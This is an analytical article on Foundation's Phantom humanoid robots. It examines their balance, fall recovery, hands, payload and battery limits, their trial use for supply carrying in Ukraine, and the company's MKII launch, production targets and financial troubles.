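A standing robot is held up by the ground, which in effect pushes on it at one point somewhere under its feet. When the robot starts to tip forward, its ankles press the toes down, which moves that point forward and pushes the body back. The point can't go beyond the end of the foot. If the robot tips too fast for that to work, it has to take a step, and the foot must land about this far ahead of the centre of mass:

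distance = speed of the centre of mass × √(height of the centre of mass ÷ *g*)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. If the centre of mass is 1 m above the ground, the square root is 0.32 seconds, so a shove that sets the body moving at half a metre per second requires a step of 16 cm.

If the toes are 15 cm ahead of the centre of mass, the ankles alone can stop a push that sets the robot moving at up to 0.47 metres per second. A 20 kg box held in front moves the combined centre of mass 8 cm forward, which leaves 7 cm and lowers the limit to 0.22 metres per second. The robot can lean back to recover the margin in front, but it still can't swing its arms to steady itself while holding the box.

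Loose ground makes it harder for the robot to balance with its ankles. When soil gives way under the toes, the push from the ground doesn't move to where the ankles were directing it, and the robot's computers have a fraction of a second to detect this. Mud is also slippery. A foot 35 cm ahead of a centre of mass 1 m high needs a coefficient of friction of about 0.35, which dry concrete easily provides. On wet clay with a coefficient of 0.2, the foot slides if it lands more than about 20 cm ahead. The robot therefore has to take shorter steps and walk more slowly, and it may slip and fall when it steps out to catch its balance.

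The MK-1 resisted pushes when Foundation showed it to the BBC, according to Humanoid Guide. That was a fair test of how it reacts to a shove on a firm floor, but not of how it handles a slipping foot. The Independent (Uganda) uses the word "crumpled" for the falls that TIME witnessed at headquarters, which suggests that the robot's legs folded. That could happen to a perfectly balanced robot if its motors lost power, and better balancing software wouldn't prevent it. Pathak had told Koetsier that heavy robots are dangerous because "electronics fail and they fall".

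A power cable may have been another hazard. Humanoid Guide states that the MK-1 has no battery, which conflicts with CNBC's complaint about its battery life and Assembly Magazine's description of batteries in the torso. Pathak told Koetsier that the factory robots were plugged in because they worked in a small area. The MK-1 that the BBC saw may have been a plugged-in version, while others had batteries. If the two in Ukraine were also plugged in, they could have tripped over the cable and could not have carried anything beyond its reach. The endurance estimates would then apply only to an MK-1 with a battery.

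### Surviving a fall and getting up

If a robot 1.75 m tall topples like a plank, its head hits the ground at about 7 metres per second, or 26 km/h. The deceleration is about 260 times gravity on a hard floor, where the head might stop within 1 cm, and about 50 times gravity in mud that gives by 5 cm. Mud therefore makes the robot fall more often but softens each impact, though water may also get in.

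Landing on an outstretched arm protects the head but strains the joints. If the arm takes twice the robot's weight at 30 cm from the elbow, the torque on the joint is about 470 newton-metres, roughly three times the peak that Foundation gives for its actuators. Foundation's gears are easy to turn backwards, so the elbow would fold under a slow push. During a sudden blow, however, the joint behaves almost as if it were locked, and the gear takes the force. This is because, with a 20:1 gear, the elbow can turn only if the motor spins 20 times as fast, which makes the rotor's inertia effectively 400 times larger at the joint.

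A falling robot can also hurt people nearby. The Phantom weighs 80 kg, and soldiers in a crowded dugout would have little room to get out of its way. Prahlad Vadakkepat, a roboticist at the National University of Singapore, says in the TIME story that a person who falls next to a baby knows how to land without hurting it, and asks whether a humanoid could do the same. Pathak told Koetsier that the Phantom was safer than most factory equipment but that he wouldn't have children around it.

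To get up, the robot has to work out how it is lying, roll over, get its feet under its body and then push, with little room for error in the order of movements. It also needs strong knees. If about 60 kg of the robot is above the knees and the thighs are 40 cm long, rising from a deep squat can take almost 120 newton-metres per knee. Rising from a kneeling position on one leg can take 235, well over the advertised peak of 160. Leaning forward reduces the torque, so an MK-1 might still manage with good technique.

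Robotic Gizmos' blog post *Phantom MK1 Humanoid Robot Teleoperated* lists "stand from a fall" as a feature, along with climbing stairs and running 100 metres. According to Humanoid Guide's summary of a BBC report, the robot cannot get up after a fall. The BBC report is better evidence because its reporter saw the robot in person, about half a year after the blog post. The blog may have copied a planned feature from a specification sheet, or the robot may have stood up once from a convenient position on a flat floor.

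Other humanoids could already get up after a fall. IEEE Spectrum's *Life-Size Humanoid Robot Is Designed to Fall Over (and Over and Over)* (2017) described an armoured robot whose designers accepted that it would fall and built it to get up again. In *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots*, He, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a controller by trial and error in simulation. The simulated robot first learned to get up using any motion that worked, however violent. It then learned slower, smoother versions that a real robot could perform from many starting positions.

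They then tested the controller on a Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, which started on its back or front on surfaces including concrete, muddy grass, snow and a slope of about 10 degrees. The robot got up in 78% of attempts, compared with 42% with the manufacturer's own controller.

A similar success rate would greatly reduce how often soldiers had to rescue a supply robot. In the earlier example, an MK-1 that fell on one trip in seven caused soldiers as much exposure as it prevented. If it got up by itself 78% of the time, they would have to rescue it on only one trip in 32. Foundation would have to cut falls by more than three-quarters to get the same result through better balance.

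The result may not carry over easily to the Phantom, because the G1 is smaller, at about 35 kg and 1.3 m tall. The Phantom's joints need roughly three times the torque for the same motion, and the robot lands hard again each time an attempt fails.

InternetUA says the Ukrainian tests showed that the robot needed stronger joints and the ability to get up unaided, and the dates lend this some support. TIME did not include fall recovery in its list of upgrades in late February, but the BBC reported in June that Foundation was planning both that and better tolerance of force. However, TIME's list wasn't exhaustive, and Foundation could have learned the same thing from the crashes in San Francisco.

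### Hands

Pathak told Business Insider that the big engineering hurdle was making a highly dexterous hand that is also reliable, easier to manufacture, light and cheap. These aims conflict. A motor for every finger joint makes a hand more dexterous, but it adds weight, cost and another part that can break, and each extra kilogram in the hand reduces the load the arm can carry by a kilogram.

The MK-1's hand is a compromise for factory work. Pathak told Koetsier that it had about 12 degrees of freedom, but that the fingers could only open and close together, not spread apart or move individually. He was happy with that for picking up and moving large parts.

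A robot has to grip a bottle firmly enough to hold it without crushing it. This is hard to do with varied objects because the robot has to estimate many of their properties. Cameras show the near side of a box, but not its weight, how slippery it is or whether its contents will shift. The hand also blocks the view just as the fingers close, so the robot then has to rely on sensors in its joints or skin.

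Friction can matter more than the fingers. A robot that lifts a box by pressing its palms against the sides needs

2 × coefficient of friction × force of each palm ≥ weight of the box

A 20 kg box weighs 196 newtons. To hold it between its palms, the MK-1 must press with 196 newtons on each side if the friction coefficient is 0.5, typical of dry cardboard. Foundation's shoulder torque figure of 119 newton-metres gives 198 newtons at a reach of 60 cm, which is just enough. On wet plastic, with a coefficient of 0.2, the same squeeze would hold about 8 kg. To lift 20 kg in the rain, the robot would have to get its fingers under the box or through a handle.

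Picking up supplies takes little dexterity if the packaging suits the robot. Fingers that all close together can hook a large, stiff handle, and the people who load the ground robot or cargo drone could pack everything in crates with such handles. That would cost far less than a new hand. Loose bottles, rope handles and soft sacks are much harder to grip. A round doorknob is also much harder because the MK-1 has no proper wrists to turn it.

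An imperfect grip might be good enough for this work. If the robot held each load securely 95% of the time, it would complete five trips without dropping a box about 77% of the time. Dropping a pack of water would keep the robot in the open for a few more seconds, but dropping a box of ammunition could be worse. Mud would make the grip less reliable because it makes surfaces slippery and clogs the gaps between finger joints.

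The hand is a greater obstacle to Foundation's plans for armed robots than to the task the company demonstrated in Ukraine, because firing a rifle requires one finger to pull the trigger while the others keep their grip.

Foundation knew about the hand's limits before the trip. In the same interview in late 2025, Pathak said the company was already building a replacement in which most of the motors sit in the forearm and pull on cables. This makes the hand lighter and lets the fingers move separately, but cables stretch, rub and eventually snap. He called the hand the last piece of hardware that needed perfecting, although the MK-1 also could not yet keep out rain or get up off the floor.

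## Phantom 2: what was promised and what was unveiled

Foundation responded to almost every complaint about the MK-1 by saying that the next model, Phantom 2, would fix the problem. Between March and July 2026, the company's description of Phantom 2's abilities changed from interview to interview.

### The promises

Sacra's investor profile has the most modest version, a robot due by 2026 with redesigned actuators and 30% more payload, which would raise capacity from 20 kg to 26 kg. TIME's March cover story, as reprinted by The Independent (Uganda), described a much more ambitious Phantom 2 that would arrive in April and carry 175 lb (79 kg). It would have waterproofing, larger battery packs, cast bodywork that is quicker and cheaper to make, and "consolidated electronics" to reduce the risk of short circuits. That presumably means fewer separate boards and connectors for water to reach.

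Phantom 2 did not launch in April. At the end of May, Pathak told CNBC that it would have "superhuman" capabilities and twice the payload of the first model, according to Militarnyi. Foundation's website lists the MK-1's payload as 40 kg. Twice that is 80 kg (176 lb), close to the 79 kg given in March, so Pathak may have been repeating the earlier figure. Militarnyi, however, gives the MK-1's payload as about 20 kg, which would put Phantom 2 at about 40 kg, a retreat from the March figure.

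In June, Pathak told the BBC that the robot would also run for about six hours, get up after a fall and withstand more force, Hiru News reports. Its hands would move in far more ways and have proper wrists. Robert Griffin of IHMC said that six hours would be "very impressive", because short runtime is a problem for every humanoid company. The BBC's reporter could not see the new model, which Foundation was building in a closed part of the site.

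In July Foundation announced a partnership with the American chipmaker AMD to develop humanoids for military and industrial use. The companies did not disclose the deal's value, Jain reported for Reuters. According to 刘, the chips planned for Phantom 2 are from the Ryzen AI Embedded X100 series, which AMD launched in January. With a powerful processor on board, the robot can run its AI models without a radio link, which would help in a cellar but shorten battery life somewhat.

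The March promises predate any results from Ukraine, but fall recovery and greater tolerance of force, added in June, could be partly a result of the tests.

### The robot that appeared in November

Foundation unveiled the Phantom MKII on 18 November, seven months after the date given to TIME. It is 183 cm tall, weighs about 88 kg and can carry up to 90 kg, according to 이. InternetUA puts the maximum load at 91 kg. Both load figures are probably conversions of 200 lb.

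The fullest description is in *Терминаторы выходят из фантастики* (2026), from the Russian technology news site SecurityLab. The robot has a 3 kWh battery that lasts four to six hours, or less at full load, and an IP67 rating for dust and water. Pathak says the joint modules are about a quarter more compact than the old ones and perform more than 1.5 times as well. The company also says the cost of parts and materials has halved, which InternetUA attributes to a simpler design.

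| Limit | MK-1 | Promised for Phantom 2 | Phantom MKII as announced | Still to be shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load | About 20 kg | 26 to 80 kg | About 90 kg, held close to the body | Walking with it on rough ground |
| Battery life | No official figure | About 6 h | 4–6 h, less at full load | Runtime with a stated load and temperature |
| Water and dust | No protection | Protection from the elements | IP67 | Results from a named laboratory, and from a worn robot |
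| Falls | Cannot get up | Gets up, withstands more force | Designers paid attention to getting up and to joint strength | Getting up unaided in mud |
| Hands | Weak, no proper wrists | More movement, proper wrists | No details in the launch coverage cited here | Gripping heavy or wet loads |
| Joint failure | One fault can disable a motor | Not mentioned | Joints replaceable on site | Time, tools and spares needed |
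| Learning | Trained by demonstration | New version of Cortex | About 60 demonstrations for some tasks | Success rate in unfamiliar places |

All the MKII figures come from Foundation. SecurityLab says the company has released recordings of a load test on a rig and of the robot working in water and dust, but that no independent test has confirmed that the robot can carry its maximum load in bad weather. A rig can test the strength of the joints without testing balance.

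Foundation's earlier advertising is a reason for caution. In spring 2026 its product page for the MK-1 mentioned a "sealed electric design", said the robot was built for harsh conditions and listed a wrist torque of 20 newton-metres. In June the BBC reported that the same model was neither dustproof nor waterproof and had no proper wrists. The word "sealed" may have applied only to the actuators, but a buyer could easily have thought it covered the whole robot, whereas an IP67 rating is harder to misread.

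Replaceable joints may be the most useful change for an army, because a crew with the right spare could repair the robot without sending it to a workshop. They don't make a motor less likely to fail, though. Changing a joint in a muddy dugout might let grit in, and the soldier has to restore the watertight seal. The IP67 rating of a new robot doesn't guarantee that it will keep water out after a repair.

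### Carrying its own weight

A load held in front of the robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by

shift = load × distance ÷ (load + weight of robot)

where the distance is how far the load's centre is ahead of the robot's own centre of mass. Suppose the MKII presses a 90 kg crate, 30 cm deep, against its chest, and the front of the chest is 12 cm ahead of the robot's centre of mass. The crate's centre is then 27 cm ahead, and the combined centre of mass moves forward by 14 cm. If the toes are 15 cm ahead, only 1 cm of margin is left. If the robot held the crate's centre 40 cm ahead, the shift would be 20 cm and it would topple unless it leaned back. SecurityLab's condition that the robot must hold the load close to its body is therefore essential.

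Leaning back by about 7 degrees would restore the margin, but it would move the robot's own centre of mass back roughly 12 cm. On a 25 cm foot, the heel is only 10 cm behind where it started. The robot would be balanced while it held the crate, but if the crate slipped, it would have to step backwards at once or fall. Carrying two 45 kg loads at its sides like suitcases would avoid this problem, if its fingers could hold them.

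One advantage of the extra mass is that a given shove moves a robot of twice the mass only half as fast. But if the loaded robot trips while walking, it needs as long a step to recover as it would unloaded, and the leg that lands has to stop twice the mass.

Lifting the 90 kg crate off the ground may be harder than carrying it. About 66 kg of the MKII is probably above its knees, so the knees have to raise 156 kg in total. With thighs 40 cm long, standing up from a deep squat under that load can take about 300 newton-metres per knee. The MK-1's actuators peak at 160. If the MKII's claimed improvement means one and a half times the torque, its actuators peak at about 240, enough by the same estimate to lift only about 56 kg from the ground. Better technique could raise that limit, but the robot might manage 90 kg only if someone handed it the crate at waist height, and drones and ground robots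 usually leave supplies on the ground.

Humanoid Hub lists a peak knee torque of about 360 newton-metres for the Unitree H1, which weighs 47 kg. The H1 needs some of that torque for running, but by comparison, the MKII may have little strength in reserve when it and its load together weigh 178 kg.

Other makers promise much smaller payloads. The robotics company Humanoid lists a two-handed payload of 15 kg and a three-hour battery for its 179 cm two-legged robot. Boston Dynamics' Atlas weighs about as much as the MKII and can carry 30 kg for sustained periods. The 90 kg seems more likely to be a maximum under favourable conditions, with a much lower limit for all-day work, though Foundation may have built much stronger joints than its competitors.

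Even carrying 50 kg at a time, the robot would need only two round trips, instead of the MK-1's five, to move 100 kg of supplies from a drop point 50 m away. At the MK-1's top speed, that would cut its time in the open from almost five minutes to about two. Many wounded soldiers weigh no more than 90 kg, and the BBC report lists recovering casualties among the jobs Foundation has in mind. But a limp body is much harder to hold close to the chest than a crate, and a fall could kill the casualty.

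### Ninety kilograms or six hours

The MKII almost certainly can't carry its full load for its full runtime. A 3 kWh battery that lasts four to six hours supplies an average of 750 to 500 watts. If the MKII used as much power per kilogram as the MK-1, which is assumed to draw 450 watts, it would draw about 495 watts when walking without a load. The battery would then last about six hours, so that figure is credible for a robot carrying nothing in mild weather.

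Suppose 500 watts divides into 200 for electronics, 150 for moving the body and 150 lost as heat in the motors. A load equal to the robot's weight roughly doubles the torque in the legs. The electronics still draw 200 watts, but the power for moving the body doubles to 300. The heat grows with the square of the torque, so it quadruples to 600. At the new total of 1,100 watts, the battery would last 2.7 hours, or 2.2 hours in the cold with a fifth of its capacity gone.

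The four-hour figure would fit a robot that works with a full load about 40% of the time and draws 740 watts on average. Such a robot could be carrying heavy boxes one way, pausing to put them down, and returning empty. SecurityLab reports the company's caveat about full loads but gives no runtime for them.

Heat might stop the robot before its battery runs out. In this example the joints lose 600 watts as heat, about the output of a small electric heater, and the sealed casings trap much of that heat. A heavily loaded MKII might have to put down its load to cool off. The battery's weight is less of a concern. At 0.2 kWh per kilogram, the battery would weigh about 15 kg, which is plausible in an 88 kg robot with more compact joints.

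For supply pickups, the larger battery mainly lets the robot wait longer. At the 250 watts assumed for an MK-1 standing still, 3 kWh would last 12 hours, compared with four hours for 1 kWh. The robot could wait through most of a winter night, when deliveries are less visible, and still have enough energy to bring in one that arrived before morning.

### Sixty demonstrations

Foundation unveiled new control software, Cortex II, with the robot. A person teaches the robot an operation by demonstrating it instead of programming each movement, and Pathak says 60 demonstrations are enough for some tasks. At two minutes each, those would take two hours, so a crew could in principle teach the robot to handle a new kind of crate in an afternoon.

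In this kind of learning, the software usually records camera images and the demonstrator's movements, then trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's next movement from the current image. The robot later makes the movement that the network predicts. Small errors accumulate. If the hand drifts 2 cm to the left, the camera shows a scene that never occurred in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is worse and the hand drifts further. Demonstrators can reduce this drift by including mistakes and showing how to correct them.

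Sixty examples cover a limited range of conditions. Four kinds of package, five kinds of light and three heights already make 60 combinations, which leaves one demonstration for each and none for other conditions, such as mud or a torn handle. A network with broad earlier training can handle some of the conditions the examples miss, which is probably how Foundation keeps the number so low. SecurityLab and InternetUA don't say which tasks Pathak meant or how often the robot succeeded at them.

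The first Cortex also learned from demonstrations. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the new version improves on it without knowing how many demonstrations the first one needed for the same tasks. AMD's processors might contribute to any improvement, but none of the three November reports mentions them, so it is unclear whether the robot on show had them.

### No reported Phantom 2 in Ukraine

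Foundation told CNBC in May that it would send Phantom 2 robots to Ukraine in 2026. No public report of such a shipment had appeared by early December. InternetUA's 24 November article on how the Ukrainian tests improved the MKII mentions only the two MK-1s sent in February.

No one has reported that Foundation has sent a robot with the improvements it links to its field tests back to the field. Production is due to start in 2027, so any MKII that reached Ukraine by the end of 2026 would almost certainly be a prototype. Foundation could have sent one without announcing it, but it had good reason to publicize a second trip because it was looking for investors and had publicized the first widely.

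In May, Pathak also said he wanted Foundation's technology in the US military and, if necessary, in front-line conflict zones within 12 to 18 months. That promise is still open, with a deadline between late May and late November 2027. SecurityLab reports that the company's defence work still mainly involves transporting loads.

### Production targets and unpaid staff

In December 2025, Foundation planned to build 40 robots in 2025 and tens of thousands over the next two years. TechCentral.ie's *US army eyes rollout of robots with human-like capabilities* (2025) gave the target as 50,000 for the US military by 2027, which is probably the sum of the yearly targets Assembly Magazine had published a few days earlier.

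| Date of report | Target | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 10,000 in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 | Assembly Magazine |
| March 2026 | 30,000 a year eventually | The Independent (Uganda) |
| May 2026 | Thousands a year, starting in 2026 | Militarnyi |
| June 2026 | At least 40,000 a year by the end of 2027 | Hiru News |
| July 2026 | A factory for 5,000 a year opening in October; construction of one for 50,000 a year starting in early 2027 | 刘 |
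| November 2026 | A few hundred at first in 2027, rising to several thousand by the end of the year | SecurityLab |

The November target is about a tenth of the June one and far more believable, though still ambitious. Building 40,000 robots a year means finishing one every 13 minutes, day and night, whereas the plan for 2025 amounted to one every nine days. SecurityLab says production will start in California, but does not say whether the factory promised for October has opened.

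Foundation hasn't published a price for the MKII. According to 刘, Pathak said in July that robots for hauling and reconnaissance would cost governments $300,000 each and industrial customers would pay about $100,000 a year to lease one. The government price is twice what Militarnyi gives for the MK-1. Halving the cost of parts would increase Foundation's margin on each sale, but an army that expects to lose robots cares about the purchase price.

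Foundation ran out of money for wages shortly before it unveiled the MKII. Employees were last paid on 15 October and had gone almost five weeks without pay by the launch, according to *Eric Trump-Backed Humanoid Startup Foundation Loses Staff Health Benefits* (Faisal, 2026). The company then told them that their health insurance had ended in October. It offered to reimburse them for temporary cover in November and blamed the benefits administrator, Rippling, which disputed this. IBTimes UK's *Crisis at Eric Trump-Backed Robot Startup as Workers Lose Health Insurance* (2026) also reported the missed pay and lost benefits.

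Foundation did not respond to Reuters, but the agency saw an email Pathak sent to employees on 8 November, in which he called the payroll problem "a timing issue, not an existential one for the company" (Jeans, 2026, *Exclusive-South Korean firm plans $150 million lifeline for Eric Trump-backed robot maker*). He also wrote that his $4.6 million loan from the company dated from August 2025 and was unrelated to the shortage.

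Pathak was confident because Base Group, a South Korean conglomerate, was preparing to invest $150 million. He told employees that Base would also set up a joint venture with Foundation to supply aluminium for the robots and lithium for their batteries. Base confirmed to Reuters only that it was considering an investment. Democratic senators had asked Base in August to explain its business ties to the Trump family, and Jeans notes that a deal could bring more scrutiny. The deal was still incomplete on 23 November, when SecurityLab reported on the robot.

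Foundation had raised $11 million from investors by then, according to figures from the data firm PitchBook that Jeans cites. Even at $20,000 each, Foundation's long-term target for mass production, 300 robots would cost $6 million, and the first ones will surely cost much more. Base's $150 million would pay for production to start in 2027, but at $20,000 a robot it would cover only about ten weeks at a rate of 40,000 a year.

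It is also unclear whether Foundation's defence research contracts will lead to large orders, according to InternetUA. Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026) reports that experts dispute the company's claims about its Pentagon contracts and battlefield deployments, and that federal records conflict with them. Some suppliers have sued the company, Focal News reports, and this could make others reluctant to deliver parts on credit.

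On 7 December Foundation announced two new directors. One is Dmitriy Chebotarev, head of Vosht Capital, Foundation's largest investor. The other, Richie Mathews, will oversee finance, look for a permanent chief financial officer and lead work on a financial plan for 2027, when MKII production is supposed to begin.
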